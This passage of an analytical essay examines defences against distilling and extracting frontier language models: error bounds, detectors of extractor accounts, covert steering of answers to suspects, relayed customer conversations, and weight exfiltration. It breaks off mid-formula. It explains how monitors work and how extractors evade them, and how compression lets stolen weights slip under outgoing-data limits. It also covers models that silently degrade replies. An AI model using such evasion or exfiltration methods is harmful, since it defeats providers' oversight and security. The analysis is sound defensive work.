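Experiments can only show that a defence holds against the extractors somebody has tried. A mathematical lower bound would cover all of them. Without a defence, more data always helps: Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, show that a student learning only from n sampled answers can bring its error down at the rate

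$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|}{n}},$$

where |S| is the number of possible inputs and |A| the number of possible answers. With 100 inputs and 10 answers, 100,000 samples give 0.1, up to a constant factor, and 400,000 give 0.05. No method improves on this rate in the worst case unless the teacher reveals more than its answers.

*Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* (2025) derives lower bounds on the student's error when a provider randomly alters its outputs. The bounds depend on the size of the alterations and the number of queries. For some kinds of alteration, the error never falls below a constant as long as the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial.

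A simpler case, with rounding instead of random changes, shows how such a floor can arise. Suppose one teacher gives "21" a probability of 76% and another gives it 84%, and the provider rounds both figures to 80% before releasing them. The two teachers now look identical, so the student has to settle on a single estimate q for both. Whatever it chooses,

$$\max\big(|q-0.76|,\;|q-0.84|\big)\;\ge\;0.04 .$$

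More queries don't help, because every query returns 80%.

The example also shows why a floor may not protect a capability. A student that gives "21" a probability of 80% is wrong about both teachers by four points, and it will still write "21". The bound limits how exactly the student can match the teacher, but an extractor wants a model that solves problems. The theory also assumes that the student learns only from the teacher's altered outputs. RL adds a second source of information, a check on whether an answer is right, which the provider's alterations don't affect.

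*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* derives a similar floor for students that learn from obscured logits. The floor rises at least as fast as the square of the strength of the obscuring. Leading providers no longer release logits with their reasoning models, so this result applies mainly to models that run on customers' own devices.

### How much extractors gain

All of this matters less if distillation contributes little to a rival's model. Anthropic reports that distillation produces significant gains in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning. It also finds that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges hardly mention those subjects. If so, refusing to answer questions on a restricted subject would protect less than it seems to, because general reasoning learned from permitted subjects would carry over to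 the restricted one. However, Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains are. It says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but not how much this improved those models.

American policy groups mostly agree with Anthropic. A June paper from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2026), argues that distillers make faster and larger gains by using American models' responses at each stage of training. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, by Cheung (2026), calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models and cites Chinese academic and industry papers that describe the methods. Those papers are good evidence that the practice is common, but they don't show what the same laboratories would have achieved without it.

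*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy organisation SCSP, discusses the extraction campaigns alongside the history of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. It measures the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. By its approximate figures, the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then widened to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158.

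Most of the narrowing of the gap came before February 2025, so it can't be explained by the largest extraction campaign in SCSP's count, Alibaba's, which ran from April to June 2026. Earlier distillation may have contributed, as OpenAI has complained of it since early 2025. SCSP says that convergence does not establish causation and that benchmarks can't separate gains due to Chinese engineering from those due to distillation.

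Sokhansanj bases the sceptical case on Anthropic's February exchange counts. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's strongest. Anthropic has since attributed a much larger campaign in July to DeepSeek, which weakens his example. But DeepSeek's models were already strong by then, so the later count doesn't explain their strength either. The February figure also left out anything DeepSeek took from other companies' models.

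Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, gives the most detailed sceptical account in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He says that distillation mainly supplies the first examples of a behaviour, in data sets of around a million prompts. A long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and RL follows, and RL now accounts for a growing share of the final performance. He therefore thinks that distillation is becoming less important. He expects it to help most when a laboratory enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead.

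Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Results from Javaheri and colleagues support him. Their Qwen student with 7 billion parameters averaged 80.4% after learning from a teacher of its own size, 80.1% with a larger teacher from the same generation, and 54.4% with Qwen3-14B, a newer and stronger model. Part of that drop may come from the test's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, which would penalise a student that had learned to reason at length.

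Lambert also thinks that extractors need the raw reasoning, because data without it would be very hard to train on. The same study partly contradicts this, since summaries and answers were enough to train at least the small models.

The comparison of training methods is the nearest thing to a public measurement of how much distillation before RL adds. Distillation added 0.5 points for the two larger Qwen students, which were already good at mathematics, and 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma, which were poor at it. This fits Lambert's view that distillation helps most where a student is weak. These are very small models, though, and the scores don't show how much computing distillation saves. Reaching the same score in half the time would be a large gain for a company.

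Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the gain also compounds, because a better model helps its owner develop the next one. A model can provide some of that help without being distilled. Anthropic says that Alibaba's staff also used Claude for research on model design and to build RL environments, the tasks on which a model practises. Claude's answers were useful to them as they would be to any engineer, and summarising or altering its reasoning traces would have made little difference.

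### What this means for coupling

A structural safeguard may face the same limit as output restriction. Wei and Shu want a teacher that gives customers full, correct answers, and an extractor would get the same answers. Their proposal can work only if those answers leave out something that the student needs and can't get any other way.

A student may also use RL to develop its own means of staying on course, whether or not it resembles the teacher's, by practising long tasks and earning a reward for finishing them. Raje and colleagues' students improved a great deal on long tasks by practising on their own mistakes, although the teacher's probabilities also guided them. Coupling would protect against RL only if it left the student with almost no chance of completing a hard task, because even occasional success gives RL something to reinforce.

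Javaheri and colleagues' results don't refute the theory, because their teachers had no coupling and they used short problems, where Wei and Shu expect a copy to do well anyway. But the results raise the standard of proof. If a coupled teacher's students looked weak straight after distillation, that would show no more than antidistillation sampling did with the Qwen student.

### The requirements of a fair comparison

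A comparison of coupling, summaries and altered outputs should test each against the same extractor. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the extractor's budgets on what a real one could spend, given its next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. The interface should match the product the provider sells, and researchers should repeat the test when the product changes. They should also report results at several budgets, because a defence may hold at 10,000 requests and fail at 40,000.

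The extractor has to be free to respond to each defence, and to choose a student from any model family. With Qwen students alone, the summary experiment would have shown nothing, because those students ended up the same with full traces, with summaries or with no distillation at all. Every student should then go through the same RL, alongside one that skips distillation. That last student makes it possible to calculate the share of the extractor's gain that a defence removes:

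$$R=\frac{A_{\mathrm{open}}-A_{\mathrm{defended}}}{A_{\mathrm{open}}-A_{\mathrm{RL}}}.$$

Here A is the score after RL of a student taught by the undefended teacher, one taught by the defended teacher, or one given RL alone. If R is 0, the defence has removed none of the gain from distillation, and if R is 1 or more, the extractor has done no better than with RL alone. In the experiment with an open teacher, R for summaries is about zero on the harder tests, but over all three tests it is (30.5 − 26.7)/(30.5 − 24.3), or 61%, because of the loss on GSM8K. Whether summaries failed therefore depends on which tests are included, and researchers should choose them before they see the results. For antidistillation sampling with the Qwen student, the denominator is 0.3 points, which is too small for R to be meaningful.

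Tests of a defence need a separate control for teacher quality. When a defence makes the teacher 10% worse, its students may do badly only because the teacher is worse, as may have happened with Llama. Training another student on an undefended teacher that is equally inaccurate would test for this. If both students perform equally well, the defence gave no more protection than selling a weaker model would have.

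None of the published tests of a defence meets all of these conditions. University researchers can rarely afford RL on large models, and Javaheri and colleagues had to limit theirs to 3 billion parameters. The providers have the computing power, the real transcripts and models of the right size. Anthropic could provide much of such a comparison by continuing its August experiment through RL and publishing the scores.

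## Whether a provider can single out extractors

A provider that could recognise extractors could give them altered answers, or none, while still giving its customers full ones. Several defences depend on this ability, including the stronger settings of antidistillation sampling and fingerprinting, and the altered responses that the American agencies recommend.

### What detectors look at

One request is rarely enough to identify an extractor, because an honest customer might send the same one. Javaheri and colleagues expect a set of related requests to be easier to judge, but finding related requests in real time is hard when they come from many accounts in different places.

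In their paper on image generators, Wang and colleagues say that such detectors measure the volume and timing of requests, near-duplicates, repeated probing of one area, and departures from what ordinary customers ask. All of these can have innocent causes. A company that uses a model to sort its support tickets may send thousands of almost identical prompts on one narrow subject. Links between accounts are better evidence. Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that Anthropic connected the accounts in the largest campaign it has reported, Alibaba's, because they all used one fixed prompt.

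Early detectors judged one account at a time. PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019), designed for image classifiers, measures how far each query is from the nearest earlier one. For ordinary users these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when an account's distances don't. PRADA performs poorly on text queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong tested it on them in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of extractors. *D-ADD* (2025), another defence for image classifiers, judges a window of an account's queries together and measures how much they differ from the model's training data.

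Liu and colleagues' own detector compares a window of traffic, which may mix many accounts, with past traffic from ordinary customers. Software turns each query into a list of numbers, and a function k scores how similar two queries are. If x and x′ are past queries and y and y′ are queries from the window, the test statistic is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

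Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 among past queries, 0.5 among the queries in the window and 0.25 between the two groups. The statistic is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.3. For a window of ordinary traffic, all three averages would be about 0.3, so the statistic would be about zero.

With windows of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. It caught every window in which at least 25% of the queries came from an extractor, 93.7% of windows in which 10% did, and 59% of windows in which 5% did. It hardly worked with small windows, catching only 1.2% of 100-query windows with a 5% extractor share on five of the fourteen test sets. The detector also needs past traffic that is free of extractor queries. When extractors had sent 5% of the past traffic assumed to be innocent, it flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows.

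These tests compared extractors' queries with fairly uniform sets of ordinary ones, such as film reviews or medical questions. Khilar ran the same kind of test on whole weeks of real chat traffic, with a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Real customers' interests change from week to week, and a detector can flag that change as an attack.

### Most flags can be wrong

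Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to extractors. A detector with 90% recall catches 900 of these. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 customers. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. If π is the extractors' share of accounts, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

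| False positive rate | Extractors flagged | Customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Anthropic may already be near the second row. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites provider figures for classifiers that ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The figures don't include recall, which is hard to measure because a provider can't count the extractors it has missed. The share of accounts that belong to extractors matters as much as the detector. If extractors held 10,000 of the million accounts, about 48% of the accounts flagged by even the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be theirs.

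People can review flagged accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who review suspicious activity before the company bans the accounts. But at 15 minutes per account, 10,890 flags would take one investigator about 68 forty-hour weeks. Most of the tens of thousands of bans, many of them made within two hours, were presumably automatic.

A second detector would also help. If it had the same error rates and were applied only to accounts the first had flagged, it would flag 810 extractors and about 100 customers, so 89% of its flags would be correct. But this assumes the two detectors' errors are independent. A company that tests models from several accounts could easily set off both a detector for narrow topics and one for linked accounts.

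### Judging many accounts together

An extractor with thousands of accounts can make each of them look ordinary. Khilar therefore looks for groups of accounts that depart from ordinary traffic in the same way. The monitor builds a profile of each account's topics and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. If y is what remains for an account, the monitor compares accounts a and b by

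$$R_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\|y_a\|\,\|y_b\|}.$$

Suppose one account's remainder is (3, 0), a strong lean towards mathematics, and another's is (0.5, 0), a slight one. Their score is 1, the maximum, because both lean the same way. An account at (0, 2), which leans towards cookery, scores 0 with either. An extractor who adds ordinary questions to every account shrinks each lean without changing its direction.

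Khilar developed the monitor on one set of chat logs, then froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks of logs. Each simulated campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. To measure what the extractor would gain, Khilar trained a 360-million-parameter student model on 3,000 queries and answers from each campaign.

| Traffic | Caught in a given week | Student's gain on GSM8K |
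|---|---|---|
| Problems from a mathematics data set | 100% | 10.4 points |
| The same, half mixed with ordinary prompts | 57% | 7.6 points |
| The campaign closest to ordinary traffic | 4% | 2.2 points |
| Customer testing a model from ten accounts | 100% | – |
| Customer testing a model from three accounts | 34% | – |

The monitor gave false alarms 1.9% of the time, or about one a year if it runs weekly. Detectors that examined each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns in the development data. The monitor also reduced how much extractors could gain without being caught. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised the student model's score by 4.4 points, 42% of the gain from the most visible campaign. That figure comes from one small student and one test, though, and students that already had some mathematical ability improved as much from the stealthy campaigns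 as from the visible ones.

The last two rows show a serious problem. The monitor detects a group of accounts that share an unusual interest, and a customer comparing models before buying one fits that description as well as an extractor does.

Extractors are also harder to detect when they hold a small share of accounts. In these tests, the extractor's accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the total. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. An extractor with 50 accounts among 100,000 would hold 0.05%.

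A monitor may correctly detect a campaign but identify only some of its accounts. In one version of the monitor, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the extractor, but these made up only 12% to 31% of the extractor's accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could find nearly all the others by comparing topics, but only by knowing the campaign's size and setting thresholds on the test data.

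The timing of requests can also reveal the rest. In Khilar's work on timing, the clue is that accounts run by the same software often take turns. If X is the number of requests an account has open at a given moment, the test statistic is

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\sum_i X_i\big)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}.$$

R is about 1 for unrelated accounts. Suppose instead that a program keeps one request open at all times and alternates between two accounts. Each account is busy half the time, so each has a variance of 0.25, but the total is always 1, so its variance is 0 and R is 0.

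Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, timing methods of this kind ranked the rest within 20 minutes. For several types of software, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen outside account 92% to 100% of the time. An extractor can evade detection by reorganising its work. This doesn't reduce its throughput when the provider's quotas are loose, but when they are tight and the extractor can run few requests at once, throughput falls to between 55% and 61% of its original level. Rate limits therefore help detection as well as limiting volume. Timing alone can't distinguish an extractor from a company that spreads its own work over several accounts, so the provider needs other evidence to start from.

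### What the provider has to keep

A provider can judge queries together only if it stores them, or at least a record of their topics. Khilar's monitor sets its thresholds from at least eight earlier weeks of data. When an extraction campaign was already present and growing in that history, the monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, so the provider should keep a trusted older copy of the history as well.

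The provider could store the topic profiles and delete the text, but the profiles would still show what each account had asked about. Khilar warns that pooling all users' queries can also open side channels that could leak private information. Some customers send confidential documents and want the provider to keep nothing. If the provider exempts them from monitoring, an extractor has a reason to pose as one of them. The timing method is less intrusive because it needs only the account and two timestamps for each request.

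### Limits on any detector that only watches queries

Some limits would remain however good the detector was. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like a campaign appears in a share π of all weeks. The detector must flag that group as often as it flags the campaign. If it catches the campaign with probability β, the innocent group alone produces false alarms in a share πβ of weeks. To keep false alarms at or below α, the provider has to accept

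$$\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such a group appears in one week in five and the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, the provider can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

Relay services may come close to this case, because their prompts come from real users. Khilar cites one that passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If those requests have the same statistical pattern as direct customers' requests, no monitor that uses only queries can tell them apart. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a relay might still be detectable if it mixes several people's conversations in one account.

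An extractor with no such supply of users is more constrained. If n is the number of queries and p the share of ordinary queries that would be useful for training, the extractor can add only about

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

useful queries before a good test notices. In the chat logs, p for mathematics was 1.48%. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, ordinary users would send about 291 useful queries, and the extractor could add about 51. This assumes that the provider already knows which accounts to watch.

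In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) proved a different kind of limit, on defences that try to detect extraction by analysing queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops extractors from reproducing the model. The paper shows that an efficient defence with a basic form of completeness cannot be sound if the protected model is equivalent to a decision tree of polynomial size. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, and polynomial size means that the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

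The proof assumes that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. The task is to find a secret set of positions from strings of bits, each labelled by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. If the secret positions are the first and third, 110 is labelled "odd" because it has one 1 there, and 101 is labelled "even" because it has two. With enough correct labels, simple algebra reveals the positions. When some labels are wrong and the strings are long, no known method is fast enough. Karchmer uses this assumption to show that an extractor can learn from queries that look innocent to any observer who can't solve the problem. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that no efficient defence can stop such extraction by analysing only the distribution of queries.

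The theorem is a weak guide to language models because nobody has shown that a large language model is equivalent to a decision tree of manageable size, and because a provider can also use payment records, network addresses and timing. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for defences based only on queries, but a detector could still catch most of the extractors that providers face.

### Changing the style of a suspect's answers

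Ngo and Chattopadhyay, in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026), propose that a provider keep answering flagged accounts, but in a style that makes poor training material. They assume that a detector already exists and test only what happens after it flags an account.

The method acts on activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a 12-billion-parameter teacher answer 200 questions normally and again in an odd style. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, v, for that style. While the teacher answers a suspect, the software changes each activation x to

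$$\tilde x=x+\alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If x has length 50 and α is 0.07, the software adds a push of length 3.5 towards the style. For each request, a secret key determines which of four styles is used: informal notes, a digression, a wrong start followed by a correction, or dense jargon. The teacher runs almost as fast as normal, and its accuracy falls only slightly.

On GSM8K, three students trained on the altered answers lost about 9% to 11% of accuracy. A stronger student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%. Digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%, even though the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other. The effect on multiple-choice tests was much smaller. All these measurements come from students that had not gone through RL, which might recover some of the loss.

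The defence also depends on catching most of an extractor's queries. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered only some of the answers, the damage to students became pronounced at 75% and above, while students did about as well at 50% or below as with no defence. One of Khilar's monitors identified 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts. Altering the answers to those accounts would therefore achieve almost nothing unless the provider could also find most of the others.

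An extractor who notices the odd style can undo the damage by having another model rewrite the answers. Students learned easily from the altered answers after a capable 14-billion-parameter model had rewritten them. Running a model of that size costs little compared with training a leading one.

### Altering answers in secret

Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer secretly altering a suspected extractor's outputs to banning the account. A ban alerts the extractor, who can cheaply replace the account, while an extractor who suspects nothing keeps paying for bad data. Telling suspects that they have been flagged also helps them learn what triggers the detector.

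The same secrecy harms customers flagged by mistake, of whom there are 9,990 in the base-rate example. One of the altered answers in the paper multiplies two children by five diaper changes a day and labels the result a "collective metabolic flux". At a stronger setting than the one used in the main tests, the teacher calculated a babysitter's pay as $9.96 instead of $10. A customer who gets such answers has paid for the normal model and has no reason to suspect that a detector flagged them. A student might conclude that the subject is too hard for them, and a researcher might publish a misleading evaluation.

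Secretly giving suspected extractors worse answers also hides the detector's mistakes from the provider. Customers who get an unexplained refusal complain, which shows the provider where its detector goes wrong, but those who get slightly worse answers may leave without complaining.

The hidden limits that Anthropic had to withdraw from Fable 5 were similar. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description, which lists steering vectors, the technique Ngo and Chattopadhyay use, among the possible methods. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

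On present evidence, a visible fallback to a weaker model is a better choice than a secret change of style. Fable 5 already uses such a fallback for flagged distillation requests. The fallback gives the extractor less to learn from and lets a customer contest the decision, whereas a capable rewriter can undo the change of style. The case for secrecy would be stronger if investigators had already confirmed that an account belonged to an extractor, because few customers would then be at risk. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the study of harm to wrongly flagged users for future work.

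## What each approach covers, by route of extraction

A detector can act only on traffic that reaches the provider, but extractors can also buy other people's conversations with the model, steal its weights, or start from a rival model that somebody else has already distilled. The table compares the four approaches on six routes. "Raises cost" means the copy becomes slower, more expensive or worse. The word in brackets names the best support available: a provider's reported results from a live service (deployment), a researcher's test (experiment), or an argument from how the method works (theory).

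| Route | Structural safeguard | Output restriction | Access control | Reuse detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting answers through accounts | Raises cost (experiment) | Raises cost (deployment) | Raises cost (deployment) | Only detects (experiment) |
| Relaying or buying other people's conversations | Raises cost (theory) | Raises cost (deployment) | Raises cost of relaying (deployment), does little about buying (theory) | Only detects (experiment) |
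| Using the model to grade answers or write tasks | Nothing (theory) | Raises cost slightly (theory) | Raises cost (deployment) | Nothing for grades (theory) |
| Stealing the weights | Raises cost slightly (experiment) | Nothing (theory) | Raises cost slightly (theory) | Only detects (experiment) |
| Copying weights from customers' devices | Raises cost (experiment) | Nothing (theory) | Nothing after delivery (theory) | Only detects (experiment) |
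| Building on a distilled model | Nothing (theory) | Nothing (theory) | Nothing (theory) | Only detects, weakly (experiment) |

No approach prevents extraction by any of these routes.

### Answers collected through accounts

All four approaches have some effect here, but an extractor can test a provider's defences before paying for much data. In its September report, Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 trial requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. The great majority failed, and the laboratory based a larger campaign on those that worked. Even if a defence stopped 99% of 12,000 attempts, 120 would succeed, and an extractor may need only one that it can repeat. A provider that notices the trials does get an early warning.

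Restricted release comes closest to prevention, since Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on its Mythos models. But suppliers and their staff need the same checks as customers. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the gap the day it learned of it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would worry most that somebody had used the key for distillation, though there is no report that anyone did.

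### Other people's conversations

According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies sent their users' conversations to Claude. Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models and showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude Opus, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges, recovered hidden reasoning from them and used it to train its own models.

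DeepSeek also relayed requests without telling its customers, but more selectively. It looked for people using programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of their requests to Opus. It too recovered reasoning that Anthropic would otherwise have shown only as a summary.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved their sessions, and later ran those sessions through Claude to make data for fine-tuning and RL. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to gather sessions from developers abroad. Most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending.

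The conversations contained names, e-mail addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise revealed working passwords from several large companies. DeepSeek passed on live credentials for a Russian government database, and requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek's customers probably didn't know their data was being passed on, and can't say whether Moonshot told its customers.

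Relaying customers' requests gives an extractor free prompts about real problems, and the traffic resembles ordinary use. Anthropic found these relays, but its report doesn't show how many others it missed.

Other companies collect users' conversations with the models. SenseTime bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that had logged them. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service exists to collect training data.

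A restriction that applies to every customer also limits what a buyer of transcripts can get, because the buyer receives the same text as the user. A restriction that applies only to suspected extractors will miss conversations that honest people had through a legitimate application. Bans can close relay accounts and some of the proxies that supply the resale market, but they can't recall transcripts already sold. A watermark stays in the text after a sale, though it can't show who collected the text. The buyer's legal position may be better than the collector's. LawAI considers the strongest trade-secret claim against distillers to be that they used unusual means, such as coordinated proxy accounts, to learn more than an ordinary customer could. A company that only bought transcripts may never have opened such an account.

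### Grading and task writing

A model's judgement of other answers is also useful for training. The Frontier Model Forum describes extractors who give a stronger model a piece of reasoning and ask it to criticise and improve it, which reveals how that model would have structured the argument. Others ask the model to grade an answer and explain what counts as quality, where the errors are and how much each one matters. Suppose a student model writes "462 = 3 × 147 + 19". The student can learn much more from a grader that explains that 3 × 147 is 441, so the remainder is 21 and every later step is wrong too, than from one that only replies "wrong".

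The Forum also describes a method in which the extractor trains a third model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. The extractor then trains the student to produce answers the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on how it differs from the teacher without the teacher having to grade its answers.

All of these methods have harmless uses, as the Forum stresses, and developers routinely use strong models to grade weaker ones. A provider could withhold the explanation of a grade, but it can't withhold the grade without refusing the task. The grade alone contains little information. A choice between "right" and "wrong" conveys at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 at most

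$$\log_2 10\approx 3.3\ \text{bits}.$$

A million such scores would fit in about 415 kilobytes, roughly the size of a plain-text novel. That can still be enough for RL, which needs only the scores.

Learning from a teacher's preferences can also go wrong. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two students that both learned to favour the responses their teacher preferred. One improved its accuracy by 16.2 points, while the other collapsed into a narrow set of faulty behaviours. The log-probability of the teacher's least preferred responses fell further than that of its most preferred ones, by 0.07 in the successful student and about 26 in the one that collapsed. Methods of this kind usually score the student with the teacher's token probabilities, which leading providers withhold, so the result is only a rough guide to what an extractor could do with written grades.

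Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' outputs, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi had Claude invent both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. Tasks are especially valuable because a working test for a programming problem can score thousands of attempts without another request to Claude. Limiting the number of requests therefore restricts task writing less than collecting answers.

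Javaheri and colleagues mention a reported case in which a rival used a closed model to provide the rewards for RL. A detector would have to distinguish this use as a grader from a customer's quality control. Reuse detection doesn't help with grades, because a number has no room for a watermark and the student trains on its own writing. Tasks written by Claude can contain the watermark, but in RL the student normally learns from its attempts at a task, not from the task's wording.

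### Stolen weights

None of the four approaches does much against weight theft, so providers rely on conventional security. One of the ten controls Anthropic lists in its February risk report limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. A large model's weights take up terabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a text reply, so a thief who has to stay under the limit needs a long time and is more likely to get caught.

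If M is the size of the weights in bits, k the factor by which the thief compresses them, r the number of bits the thief can send out each day and p the daily chance of detection, the time needed and the chance of escaping detection are

$$T=\frac{M}{k\,r},\qquad P=(1-p)^T.$$

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, apply this to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Under their assumptions for a text-only service, a thief already inside the system can send out about 600 megabytes a day. Without compression, the theft takes about 6,000 days, and with a 0.1% daily chance of detection it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time. If each user also gets one image a day, the provider has to allow far more outgoing data, and the thief could extract the compressed weights in under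 four days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out images and audio.

The detection rate is a guess, and the compression tests used small models. After roughly 28-fold compression and some retraining, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 48.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The original scored 56.5%, and random guessing would score about 25%. A thief would get a damaged model, but repairing it would cost far less than training one from scratch.

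Under two-person approval, an employee needs a colleague's consent to access the weights. A single stolen password or dishonest employee is then not enough to gain access, though two people working together could still do so. Anthropic also requires staff to log in with physical security keys, which protect against fake login pages, and allows only approved software on their computers.

Secure hardware can protect the servers. Brown and colleagues note that some Nvidia processors check that only authorised firmware and software can run, but not every server uses this feature. Processors that can isolate a whole computation give more protection, because the weights can stay encrypted everywhere outside the isolated area. A thief who copied the encrypted weights from storage would also need the key to use them.

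*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends limits on outgoing data, identity checks, and a rule that a server may send a message only in reply to a request. Monitoring can reduce a leak through a compromised server but can't stop it completely. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) report in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that their monitor misses some of the slowest leaks.

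Anthropic designed its controls to stop most non-state attackers, but not state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or insiders with access to systems that process the weights. The August risk report kept those exclusions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes no leading developer can yet defend against such attackers. thezvi finds this unacceptable, partly because Anthropic now has an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Outsiders can't distil that model because it isn't sold, so the main ways to get it are stealing the weights and misusing an insider's access.

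Changes to the weights add little protection. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but only by 3% to 10%. They had more success with a hidden 128-bit mark that records when and where the provider made a copy. They recovered the mark without errors after further training, but didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. If a stolen model turned up, such a mark could help the provider work out which server had leaked it.

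### Copies outside the provider's control

Once a model runs on a customer's device, the provider can no longer ban the user or cap the number of queries, so access control is limited to choosing which customers receive the model. Locking the weights makes copying harder, though researchers have broken several of the locks. A mark in the weights can identify a copy later, and a different mark for each customer could show whose device it came from.

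Building on a distilled model is harder still to control. If a company distils Claude and publishes its student's weights, any developer can download the student and adapt it or use it as a teacher without sending Anthropic a request. The developer has not agreed to Anthropic's terms and may not know where the model's abilities came from. Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which anyone can download, are a likely example.

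The provider's defences can still help indirectly by making the first student worse. The provider has the best chance of protecting the capability before anyone publishes the first copy. After that, only reuse detection is left, and it works poorly because a developer who adapts a downloaded model may train it further in a way that hides the signal.

### How closing one route shifts effort to another

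ai.rud.is reports an argument from the August risk report that better defences against distillation make weight theft more attractive. Stricter customer checks, limits on customers' right to have no data stored, and distillation defences all raise the price of using the model's abilities without its safeguards. Stealing the weights doesn't become any easier, but it looks better by comparison.

An extractor would prefer theft to distillation when

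$$s\,V_w-C_w\;>\;V_d-C_d,$$

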